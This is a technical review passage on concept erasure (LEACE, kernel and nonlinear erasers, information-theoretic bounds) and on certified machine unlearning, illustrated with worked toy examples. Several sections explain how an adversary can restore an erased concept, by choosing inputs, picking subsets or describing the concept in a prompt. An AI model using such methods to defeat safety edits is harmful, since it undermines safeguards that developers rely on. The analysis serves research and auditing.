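The theorem concerns average loss, so it is weaker than the claim in the abstract that LEACE prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept. Suppose each person is represented by one number, which is −1 for 90% of women, 9 for the other 10%, and 0 for all men. Both groups have a mean of 0, so training a linear classifier with a convex loss gives nothing better than a constant guess. But if the groups are equally large, a threshold set by hand at −0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly.

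### The smallest linear edit

LEACE is also the name of the eraser that Belrose and colleagues derive from this result:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and an attribute with two values gives only one. The formula finds each vector's component along these directions, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

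This map has the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited vectors of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that equalise the class means. It minimises that average for every distance that comes from an inner product, so an editor doesn't have to decide how much each coordinate matters. Nobody has a minimality result this strong for image generators, where changing the distance can change which edit is smallest.

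An editor who knows each vector's attribute can change the vectors even less than LEACE does by shifting every class to a common mean. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other way of equalising the means, affine or not, changes the vectors less. LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so it also works on vectors whose attribute is unrecorded.

Belrose and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The attribute and the first coordinate are each +1 or −1, chosen independently, and the second coordinate is their sum. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

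| Attribute | Original vector | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | – | 2 | 1 |

All the information about the attribute is in the second coordinate, so the obvious edit is to set that coordinate to zero. LEACE instead replaces it with the first coordinate, which contains no information about the attribute but is correlated with the second. This halves the mean squared change compared with setting it to zero. After either edit, vectors with opposite attributes coincide, so in this example no classifier can tell them apart.

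LEACE's edit is also small on real data. After it was applied to biographies embedded by BERT, an older language model, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's representations, LEACE took out 17 of 768 dimensions. INLP, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction it uses, took out 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the attribute readable.

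### Equal means, different classes

Now take four other points, all equally likely. The attribute is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the vectors are already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But the product of the coordinates, x₁x₂, equals the attribute, so a classifier with this one quadratic term is always right.

Dropping the second coordinate would defeat every classifier, because the remaining coordinate would be 1 half of the time and −1 the other half in each class. The mean squared change is 1, whereas linear guardedness requires no change. The smallest sufficient edit therefore depends on which classifiers it has to defeat.

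One remedy is to add nonlinear terms such as x₁x₂ as extra coordinates and erase linearly in the larger space. Kernel methods do this without computing the extra coordinates. They use a kernel, a function of two vectors that equals their inner product in the larger space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) trained a projection that removes one direction in that space against a linear classifier that predicts the attribute. They then trained a small network to reproduce the effect on ordinary vectors.

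They tested this on GloVe word vectors for words that lean male or female. Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel they tried predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser scored between 49% and 75% on average, depending on the kernel. But a polynomial classifier with different settings from the eraser's still scored 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

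Each kernel has its own extra coordinates, so removing a direction from one kernel's coordinates can leave the attribute readable in another's. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also point out, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, that the method stops only linear classifiers even in the eraser's own space, so a nonlinear classifier using the same features can still succeed. Ravfogel and colleagues called complete nonlinear erasure an open problem, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described it as largely open three years later.

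### How much information can survive

To defeat every classifier, the edited vector must be statistically independent of the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) builds on earlier theory about privacy to work out how much of the original vector can survive. Let X be the original vector, Y its attribute and Z the edited vector. The entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once one knows Y. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the amount that Z reveals about X. If I(Z; Y) = 0, then

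I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|Y)

The eraser computes Y from X alone, so once X is known, Y adds no information about Z. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(Z; X) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X|Y). The first term is zero by assumption and the second is at most H(X|Y), so I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|Y).

The four points with equal means reach this bound. The attribute accounts for one of their two bits, and dropping the second coordinate leaves the other.

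The setting assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, more than there are attribute values, and that no vector occurs with two different attribute values. The second assumption would be hard to meet for horses and donkeys if their activations overlap as much as the estimates of κ suggest. When it holds, the vector determines the attribute, so H(X|Y) = H(X) − H(Y), and an eraser that reaches the bound loses exactly as many bits as the attribute contains, which is one bit for an evenly split yes-or-no attribute.

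The eraser is simplest when the groups have matching probabilities. Suppose the women's vectors are a and b, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the men's are c and d, with the same probabilities. The eraser sends a and c to one output, and b and d to another. Each output is as likely for women as for men, so gender can't be inferred from it. Anyone who knows the gender can still work out the original vector.

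If the men's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the eraser has to use randomness. The method in *Fundamental Limits* picks a common distribution of outputs and matches each group to it at random, in a way that keeps as much information as possible. Finding the best match is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits. The paper states that the bound is out of reach when the probabilities differ. That seems too pessimistic, because three outputs are enough to reach it here:

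| Output | Vector if a woman | Vector if a man | Probability in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | 0.5 |
| 2 | a | d | 0.2 |
| 3 | b | d | 0.3 |

The eraser sends a to output 1 with probability 5/7 and otherwise to output 2, and it always sends b to output 3. It always sends c to output 1, and it sends d to output 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to output 3. Each output is as common in one group as in the other, and the output and the gender together identify the vector. If the groups are equally large, the eraser keeps the full 0.94 bits that the bound allows. It would keep at most 0.70 bits if it used one group's own distribution for the outputs, as the paper often does.

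An edit that reaches the bound isn't necessarily small or useful. Mutual information doesn't depend on what the vectors mean, so an eraser that pairs a female nurse with a male mechanic can preserve as much information as one that pairs her with a male nurse. When all the vectors are equally likely, the paper's method permits any one-to-one matching between the groups, including matchings that move the vectors a long way.

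In tests on artificial data with three coordinates, the eraser removed all measured information about the attribute, and it reached the bound when the groups' probabilities matched. LEACE kept a lot of information but revealed much more about the attribute than the eraser did. Two trained nonlinear methods hid the attribute well but lost much of the other information.

Removing a concept exactly from real embeddings is harder because nobody knows their distribution. The program had to estimate it from samples to remove gender from GloVe embeddings and religion from OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. The edited embeddings revealed less about the attribute than those from the other methods, and kept about as much information as those from the nonlinear methods. But the proof requires the true distribution, so it doesn't cover these results.

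Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting an attribute without ruining the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They reason that a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form. No feasible program could then find the attribute and remove only that, but anyone with the key could read it.

### Training towards independence

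Recent methods train networks to approach independence without knowing the distribution. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC, which sums the squared covariances between functions of the vector and functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on BERT's embeddings of biographies labelled by gender and of two sets of tweets labelled by race. The best earlier methods left gender or race predictable with an accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. Obliviator brought the accuracy of several nonlinear classifiers close to chance.

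This is strong experimental evidence but not a proof, because training minimises an estimate of HSIC on a sample, and a small estimate doesn't guarantee zero dependence. The results also depend on the makeup of the sample. Erasing race reduced accuracy at predicting sentiment more when Akbari and colleagues skewed the mix of races within each sentiment class.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce Z from the vector X, and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the attribute Y. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of Y, then I(Z; X) = H(X|Y), so the encoder removes no more information than it must to erase Y. The theorem assumes that everything else in X is independent of Y, so the groups again have matching probabilities. This assumption is doubtful for biographies, because some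 professions have far more women than others.

Simai and colleagues also say that their guarantee covers the ideal solution and doesn't show that training finds it. In their tests on BERT embeddings of biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while reducing gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. On embeddings from LLaMA, a newer language model, they compared the methods at about 63% gender accuracy, so some information about gender probably remained.

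*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* objects to another group of methods, which learn functions that become nearly non-invertible in training but remain invertible. Because an invertible function loses no information, a strong enough classifier could still recover the attribute, just as an adversary who chooses embeddings can undo an invertible edit to a linear layer.

### From vectors to pictures

These theorems concern the average success of a classifier that an adversary trains on vectors from a fixed distribution. An adversary who chooses a generator's inputs needs no classifier and only has to find one input that produces the concept. The theorems therefore don't bound ε for an image generator.

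Suppose the four points with equal means are the embeddings of four prompts, and the later layers draw a horse whenever x₁x₂ is positive. The embeddings are linearly guarded without any edit, yet the prompt at (1, 1) always produces a horse.

Full independence wouldn't necessarily stop the model from drawing horses either, just as zero mutual information wasn't enough for SCORE. If the eraser drops x₂, the prompts at (1, 1) and (1, −1) both become (1, 0), and the later layers might draw a horse for both. The information projection on outputs, by contrast, directly limits how often horses appear.

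Later layers can also recompute an attribute that an eraser has removed from each vector separately. Suppose the attribute is the product of x₁ and x₂, each of which is independent of it. If one token's vector contains x₁ and another's contains x₂, an attention layer can bring them together and a nonlinear layer can then multiply them. Stable Diffusion also feeds in the text again at every cross-attention layer, so erasing an attribute from the activations at one layer doesn't keep it out of the next.

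For language models, Belrose and colleagues tried to solve this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes all the later activations. Removing part of speech this way raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. It raised the loss of Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by token frequency alone. Making the smallest edit at each layer can therefore still change the output a lot. Part of speech is an extreme case, since a language model depends on it for nearly every word, and Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing still needs tests on much narrower concepts.

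The proofs also depend on the distribution of the data, which an adversary can ignore. LEACE equalises the class means in the sample used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the means aren't necessarily equal in new data. They may also differ within a subset that the adversary picks. For example, if the adversary keeps only the two points with x₁ = 1 from the four points with equal class means, the attribute equals x₂ and a linear classifier can predict it without error.

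He and colleagues prove that erasure across a whole population often has to leave a leak of this kind. Suppose 80% of the women in a collection and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a doctor. Take any linear score, and suppose its average is the same for women and men among the nurses (m₁) and also among the doctors (m₀). The overall averages are then

women: 0.8 · m₁ + 0.2 · m₀

men: 0.2 · m₁ + 0.8 · m₀

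The overall means are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the score no longer separates nurses from doctors on average. An eraser that equalises the overall means must therefore either destroy the linear signal for profession or leave some linear information about gender within a profession. He et al. tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using embeddings from four image models. After LEACE, information about the erased attribute remained within groups in all four models' embeddings.

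The results on the biographies were similar. Before erasure, the rate at which a classifier correctly identified people's professions differed between women and men in the same profession by 0.198 (root mean square across professions). LEACE reduced this gap to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited vectors.

LEACE's map removes at least one dimension completely for every input, even vectors far from the data, as the toy layer does when s = 0. In the example where the second coordinate is a sum, every output satisfies x₂ = x₁, so no input can produce (1, 2). If the later layers received only the edited vector and drew the target only when x₂ − x₁ was above 0.5, the edit would achieve ε = 0 even against an adversary who could choose any vector. Using this in an image generator would require a proof that the later layers can't draw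 the target without the linear quantity that the edit removes, whatever else reaches them, and none of these theorems provides one.

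## What do guarantees for deleting training data promise about concepts?

Researchers have also proved guarantees for whole trained models, but only for deleting particular training examples. A company that must remove a cartoon character could delete every picture of him from its training set and apply a certified method to the finished model, but the certificate would cover only the deletion of those pictures. It would not prove that the model can no longer generate the character.

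### Closeness to retraining

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give the usual definition of certified data unlearning. It compares two random procedures. One starts from the model trained on everything and tries to remove the chosen examples. The other is a reference procedure that never has access to them. For any set O of possible weights, let P(O) be the probability that the unlearning procedure ends with weights in O, and Q(O) the same probability for the reference. The guarantee is that for every O

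P(O) ≤ e^(ε_d) · Q(O) + δ and Q(O) ≤ e^(ε_d) · P(O) + δ

The subscript d, for deletion, distinguishes this ε from the unrelated one in ε-robust removal. ε_d limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε_d = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, common choices in experiments, an outcome that occurs in 1% of reference runs can occur in at most 2.7% of unlearning runs. If a fair coin decides which of the two models an investigator receives, the investigator can guess which one it is correctly at most 73% of the time at ε_d = 1, but up to 99.3% of the time at ε_d = 5.

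The unlearned model can be compared with a model simply retrained without the deleted data. Koloskova and colleagues mostly compare it with a retrained model that has also been through the unlearning procedure, with nothing to delete, so that both models contain the same kind of noise.

The definition mentions no concept and no detector, but it does have a consequence for an adversary who chooses inputs. Let O be the set of all weights for which at least one allowed input produces the target with probability above ε. The definition covers every set of weights, including this one, so

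Pr[unlearned model has such an input] ≤ e^(ε_d) · Pr[reference model has one] + δ

The adversary may inspect the weights before choosing the input, as in ε-robust removal. If 1% of reference models had an input that restores the concept, at most 2.7% of unlearned models would have one.

This guarantee is stronger than any the editing methods provide, but it is relative to the reference models. If every reference model has a restoring input, the right-hand side is above 1 and the bound is vacuous. This happens whenever the adversary can choose any starting noise for a deterministic sampler, since some noise then produces the target whatever the network has learned. For ordinary prompts, the bound's usefulness depends on whether a model can draw the character without having trained on pictures of him.

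### A Newton step and some noise

Certificates are easiest to obtain for convex models, whose loss has a single lowest point. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) credit Guo and colleagues (2020) with one of the first certified methods, which removes examples from a linear classifier with one Newton step. A Newton step approximates the loss by a parabola and moves the model's parameters to the parabola's lowest point.

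Suppose the model is a single number w, and training minimises the sum of ½(w − y)² over ten data points y. The best w is their average, say 5. To delete a point with y = 14, we look at the loss on the other nine. Its slope at w = 5 is 14 − 5 = 9 and its curvature is 9, so the Newton step is

w_new = 5 − 9/9 = 4

The nine remaining points add up to 36, so retraining also gives 4. The step needed only the old model, the deleted point and the curvature.

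It's exact here because the loss really is a parabola. The loss of a logistic regression isn't, so a Newton step lands near the retrained weights but not on them. Convexity limits the remaining distance r: if the curvature is at least μ everywhere, r is at most the length of the gradient at the new weights divided by μ. Gaussian noise can then hide the difference. Adding noise with standard deviation

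σ = (r / ε_d) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

to each weight of both models makes them satisfy the definition, for ε_d up to 1. With ε_d = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8 times r.

More deletions require more noise. Removing k of n examples moves the best weights by an amount roughly proportional to k/n, and the error of the Newton step grows roughly with the square of that move. Deleting ten times as many examples therefore requires about a hundred times as much noise. Sekhari and colleagues (2021) study a method's deletion capacity, which is the number of examples it can delete before the model becomes too inaccurate on new data. A popular character may appear in many thousands of training pictures, so deleting them all would use far more of this capacity than deleting one person's holiday photographs.

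Another route is differentially private training, which adds noise throughout the original training so that no example has much influence. Deletion then requires no further work. But the noise must cover whole groups of examples at once, and its variance grows at least with the square of the group's size. Koloskova and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The private model never got above 20% accuracy in 50 epochs, even with a much weaker guarantee (ε_d = 50).

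### What neural networks pay

A neural network's loss has many low points, so a small gradient doesn't show that the weights are near those of a retrained model. Most certificates for such losses require additional assumptions. According to Koloskova and colleagues, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) needs a smooth loss and a known minimum curvature at a unique best model.

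Their own method, noisy fine-tuning, works for any loss. It first scales the weights down, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀, so that any two starting models are at most 2C₀ apart. Then it trains on the retained data with

x_{t+1} = (1 − γλ) · x_t − γ · clip(g_t) + noise

where x_t is the vector of all the weights after t steps, g_t is the gradient, γ the learning rate and λ the strength of a pull towards zero. Clipping limits the gradient to a length C₁. Two runs from different starting points can therefore drift apart by only a limited amount per step, the pull towards zero brings them together, and the noise hides what difference remains. When the guarantee is reached, ordinary training on the retained data repairs the model. This can't weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the deleted examples.

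The method takes less computation than retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the training data from a network with 20,000 weights. Their method took 10 epochs to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining, and 23 epochs to reach 50%, compared with 30. For a set of handwritten digits, they used a network of about 4,000 weights.

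In the run they plot in detail, the noisy phase lasted 30 steps and reduced accuracy to almost zero. Within about an epoch, accuracy then rose above the level that retraining had reached. They take this as a sign that useful information had survived, but the settings they report make that doubtful. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, each step halves the weights before adding noise, so less than a billionth of the original weights remains after 30 steps. The clipped gradients add a vector of length 0.2 at most, while noise of 0.25 per weight builds up to a length of about 41. The network may instead have ended up at a better starting point for training than the usual random one.

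The method's advantage over retraining was smaller in a more realistic test, which kept a network pretrained on public images fixed and applied unlearning only to three added layers. The method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Koloskova and colleagues certify the whole model because the fixed network was not trained on the private data. That reasoning is valid for deleting data, but if the public images include the character, the fixed network may still contain his likeness.

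Model size is the main obstacle. Noise of size σ on each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d, so at the same σ, the noise would be about 775 times as long for FLUX.1's 12 billion weights as for a network with 20,000. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) shows the effect on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier. Noisy fine-tuning cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training didn't restore it. The paper also proves that the existing analysis doesn't allow a smaller σ, though another proof might.

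Noisy fine-tuning is limited partly because its certificate covers more than deletion requires. The certificate holds for any two starting models within the length limit, including a random, untrained one. If a few steps from the trained model reliably gave good accuracy, the same steps from a random model would have to give nearly the same accuracy, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. So a method of this kind can't guarantee both good accuracy and much less computation than retraining.

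Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case distance between starting models with a bound, Δ, which the distance between the original and retrained models exceeds only with a small probability ρ. They also divide the space of weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. With both changes, they deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10 in 51 seconds, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. Test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for the retrained model.

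This certificate is conditional on the value of Δ, which is estimated from just ten pairs of training runs. A value that held for only 74% of pairs would still hold for all ten about one time in twenty. Such an estimate is hard to reconcile with δ = 10⁻⁵, which allows one exception in 100,000.

The unlearned classifier got every picture of the deleted class wrong, as did the retrained one. This doesn't establish that the procedure would remove a concept from a generator, because training doesn't teach a classifier to use a label that never occurs in its data, and a generator doesn't work by picking from a list of labels. The edit also isn't minimal in the sense used for concepts, because the procedure adds noise to every weight, including weights unrelated to the target.

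### Altered inputs

Hsu and colleagues ask whether a deletion guarantee survives small changes to the input. They look at deleted pictures after adding a little noise, and compare how often the unlearned and retrained models still classify them correctly:

residual knowledge = Pr[unlearned model is right] / Pr[retrained model is right]

A residual knowledge value above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises altered copies of the deleted pictures better than it should. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where half of the pictures in one class were deleted, more than 7% of the deleted pictures showed residual knowledge under a perturbation of size 0.03.

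A valid certificate covers altered inputs in one sense. Hsu and colleagues point out that anything computed from the unlearned and retrained models, including adversarial examples built from their weights, is at least as hard to tell apart as the models themselves. However, the guarantee compares distributions of models, so one unlearned model can still disagree with one retrained model on particular pictures. Hsu and colleagues put the probability that such a pair differs by more than a factor of e^(2ε_d) at 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε_d)), about 3 in 100,000 for ε_d = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This looks more like an upper bound than a prediction, because exact retraining also satisfies the definition and leaves no difference to detect.

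They then prove that disagreement near a given input is "inevitable" in high dimensions. The proof assumes that inputs lie on a sphere and that the two models already agree on at most half of it. The region where the models disagree then covers at least half the sphere, and in high dimensions any region that large is known to lie close to almost every point. Even with this assumption, the probability that the theorem guarantees is no more than the same 3 in 100,000.

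The experiments are more informative than the theorems, but they don't refute any certificate. Hsu and colleagues tested four methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier with millions of weights. Each method has a guarantee in some setting, but Guo's certificate is for linear classifiers, and the one for noisy gradient descent requires a smoothness constant that, according to Koloskova and colleagues, is hard to compute for modern networks. A method based on a linear approximation of the network came close to retraining on the standard measures but still had residual knowledge above 1, presumably because the approximation leaves out the network's curvature.

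The comparison also lacks a baseline. Some of the 7% could be chance, because two models retrained from different random starting points would also disagree on some altered pictures. The plotted curves don't show this variation because they define retraining as exactly 1.

To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune on the retained pictures while raising the loss on altered copies of the deleted ones. The resulting model misclassified 14.6% of the deleted pictures, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model, so it forgot more than retraining would. They regard this as tolerable. For concept removal it would be welcome, since the aim there is to lose the target, not to match a model that didn't see some of its pictures. Hsu and colleagues leave generative models as an open problem, but note that an image-to-image model can regenerate forgotten content from part of a picture.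 In tests by Lu and colleagues, edited models did much the same when they took over a half-finished picture.

### Two datasets, one model

Differentially private training prepares for deletion in advance, but the other certified methods described so far use information beyond the model and the deleted examples, such as the retained data or the curvature of the loss on that data. Many concept edits use much less, often only the model and a few prompts. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that data deletion with so little information is impossible for many ordinary learning methods.

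Their argument works with points on a line. Each point has a label, positive or negative, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the rightmost negative and the leftmost positive. Consider two datasets:

| | Negative | Positive | Threshold | Threshold after deleting one positive at −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | −10 | −9, −9 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Dataset B | −10 | −9, 10 | −9.5 | 0 |

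Both cases give the same model and the same request, so an unlearner that is given only these must treat the two cases alike. But retraining gives −9.5 in one case and 0 in the other, so no single answer is right for both.

Randomizing the unlearner doesn't solve the problem. Let T be the distribution of its output, which is the same in both cases, and let Q_A and Q_B be the distributions that T has to match. Each is the distribution of the retrained threshold plus the noise the unlearner adds when asked to delete nothing. Let u be the probability that this noise moves a threshold by nearly half the gap or more, here about 4.75. Then Q_A puts at least 1 − u of its probability in a region around −9.5, and Q_B puts at least 1 − u in a separate region around 0.

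Radić and colleagues measure closeness by the Rényi divergence of order α. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average of T/Q over samples from T. If this is at most ε_R, where the R stands for Rényi, then for any event E

T(E) ≤ √( e^(ε_R) · Q(E) )

The two regions don't overlap, so T can't put more than half of its probability in each. Say it puts at most half in the region around 0. It then lands outside that region at least half of the time, while Q_B does so with probability at most u. With u = 0.1,

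0.5 ≤ √( e^(ε_R) · 0.1 )

so e^(ε_R) is at least 2.5 and ε_R at least 0.92. The same reasoning with the (ε_d, δ) definition gives 0.5 ≤ 0.1 · e^(ε_d) + δ, or an ε_d of at least 1.61 when δ is negligible.

These values aren't alarming by themselves, but an unlearner reaches them only by being very inaccurate. On a line that runs from −10 to 10, u = 0.1 means noise with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A more accurate unlearner has a worse guarantee:

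| u | Least ε_R (α = 2) | Least ε_d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | 5.52 | 6.21 |

Other learners do worse, such as the support vector machine, which picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Radić and colleagues construct pairs of datasets for which its retrained weights are arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε_R holds for every dataset when the amount of noise is fixed.

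Such pairs are common. Suppose τ labelled examples are always enough to single out any classifier the learner can choose. Take a small dataset of at most τ examples and add τ + 1 copies of a set that singles out some other classifier. A learner that minimises its mistakes will choose that other classifier, because the copies outnumber the examples in the small dataset. Deleting the copies leaves only the small dataset, which could have been any of several.

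### What the model would have to remember

A learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by storing more about its training data. In the extreme case, it stores all the data and the unlearner retrains. Radić and colleagues use the mutual information between the model and the data to calculate the storage that deletion requires.

For one family of datasets in a version of the threshold problem with n examples and N possible positions, the ordinary model contains log₂(N/n) bits about the data. A model that supports requests to delete up to m examples needs up to m times as many bits, provided that m is at most n/2. With 100 examples and 102,400 positions, the ordinary model contains 10 bits. An unlearner that handles 50 deletions without error would need a model containing at least 500 bits. If it may return the wrong threshold a tenth of the time, the minimum falls to about 427.

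For ridge regression, Radić and colleagues describe a family of datasets for which every fitted coefficient is zero, so the model contains no information about which dataset produced it. With 800 examples, exactly deleting single examples would still require at least 158 bits of information about the dataset.

This result is awkward for privacy because the model would have to memorise its training data to forget parts of it on request. A developer can avoid this by storing the data outside the model.

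### Why the theorem doesn't cover concepts

The impossibility arises because deletion must match a retrained model, which depends on data that the original model no longer contains. Concept removal doesn't have to match a retrained model. Suppose that in the threshold example the "concept" is calling −9 positive. Moving the threshold from −9.5 to just above −9 is the smallest change that removes it, and finding that change takes no knowledge of the training data.

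The same holds for an image generator. The minimal edit depends on the original model, the detector, the allowed inputs and the chosen distance. Someone with the weights has all of these, so they have the information needed to find the edit, though computing it may be very hard. Radić and colleagues say that weaker, task-level kinds of forgetting might need much less memorisation, but leave the question open. They also leave applying their bounds to large modern models for future research.

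Their theorem means that a developer who edits a model using only the words "Van Gogh" can't in general claim that the result is what training without Van Gogh would have produced.

### Why raising the loss fails

Gradient ascent, the most obvious way to forget an example, reverses training by raising the loss on that example, often while training continues on the retained data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) compared 100 classifiers unlearned this way with 100 retrained ones by how confidently each classified every picture. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or ruined it. For one set of pictures, some runs came closer to matching the retrained models without ruining the model, but they used about a quarter as much computation as retraining to delete 0.2% of the data.

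One reason is that a model retrained without the deleted examples usually does well on them. If an unlearner deletes 1,000 examples at random, the retrained model's accuracy on them will be within five percentage points of its accuracy on new data at least 98.6% of the time. Making the model get them wrong therefore moves it away from the retrained one. This applies to any random set, and more strongly to larger ones.

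Ascent also doesn't account for what the deleted and retained examples have in common. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a logistic regression with an exponential loss and a penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, every example supports the same single weight. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best weight is 1.75. It stays at 1.75 after some of the examples are deleted, because the remaining ones still support it, so the correct edit is to change nothing. But ascent on the deleted examples cancels descent on the retained ones, which leaves only the penalty, and the weight goes to zero. In other cases, the retrained weight and the one found by ascent lie on opposite sides of the original, so even the first step moves away from the retrained weight and stopping early doesn't help.

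Further training may not repair the damage. In another of their examples, a small classifier gets 13 of 14 points right. Retraining without two of the points keeps the same boundary, which gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. Gradient ascent on the two deleted points instead cancels the effect of two retained points at the same position, and the boundary moves so that only 10 of the 12 are right. The new boundary is a local minimum of the loss on the retained points, so gradient descent from there doesn't return to the original one.

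Gradient ascent can still be a reasonable way to remove a concept, because a concept edit is supposed to make the model worse at the target. Of the edits that Lu and colleagues tested, gradient ascent best resisted embeddings chosen by an adversary, though it also damaged unrelated concepts. Such damage has a similar cause in data deletion and concept removal, since the target shares weights and features with what the editor wants to keep.

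### What an auditor can check

Developers often test deletion with a membership inference attack, a program that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) explain in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that the attack's raw score is misleading. Retraining the model without the deleted examples removes them perfectly, but it doesn't always get the best score, because the attack makes mistakes. For example, the attack might tend to guess that any sharp photograph was in the training data.

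To fix this, Tu and colleagues divide the data at random into retained, deleted and never-used examples, and measure how differently the attack behaves on the deleted and never-used ones. Across all possible divisions, each photograph is deleted as often as it is never used, so averaging the measurements cancels the attack's biases. Retraining then scores exactly zero against every attack, and a certified method can't score above a limit set by ε_d and δ. The full average takes too much computation, so they propose a test that swaps the deleted and never-used sets.

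A test of this kind evaluates a method over many runs, so it can't show whether a company deleted someone's photograph from one particular model. Thudi and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can tell this from the weights alone. As Mavrothalassitis and colleagues summarise the argument, training is random, so evaluators have to assess the algorithm rather than an individual model.

The same point holds for Dataset A without any randomness. Its threshold is −9.5 both before the deletion and after retraining, so a developer who ignored the request would have exactly the same model as one who honoured it. Inspecting the model therefore cannot show whether the developer complied. Proof of deletion has to come from other evidence, such as a record of the training run that an auditor can check.

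Concept removal is easier to audit in this respect because the auditor doesn't need to know how the developer arrived at the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can search for inputs that restore the concept, without access to the training data. A perfect record of the training run would prove that the character's pictures were gone, but the auditor would still have to search for those inputs.

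## Can a model produce a concept it was never taught?

Certified data unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the deleted data. To remove a concept, that data would have to include everything that shows it. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's outputs. For example, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can generate a particular number even if it never appeared in the training data.

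If the retrained model shows the target 60% of the time for some allowed input, an edit can match retraining or achieve ε-robust removal with ε = 1%, but not both.

Sometimes the retrained model produces the concept only because the deletion was incomplete. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey, because the training set includes people's own photographs of him from places like Disney World. Deleting every image that contains the concept also removes whatever else the model could have learned from those images. *Pristine Models* (2026) notes this drawback, but still uses a model trained only on concept-free images as its reference for safety.

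### Horses, stripes and a description

Even a perfect deletion may not be enough. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can put deleted knowledge back through the prompt. Applied to an image model that has never seen a zebra, the argument has four premises:

1. The model can draw horses and stripes, and the developer wants to keep both.
2. The model can combine things that it never saw together.
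3. The adversary may describe the combination, for example as "a stocky white horse with black stripes and a short upright mane".
4. The detector judges the picture, not how the model came to draw it.

Some allowed prompt therefore produces a zebra. To prevent this, the developer must remove the concept of stripes or horses from the model, weaken its ability to combine concepts, restrict the prompts, or suppress this particular combination.

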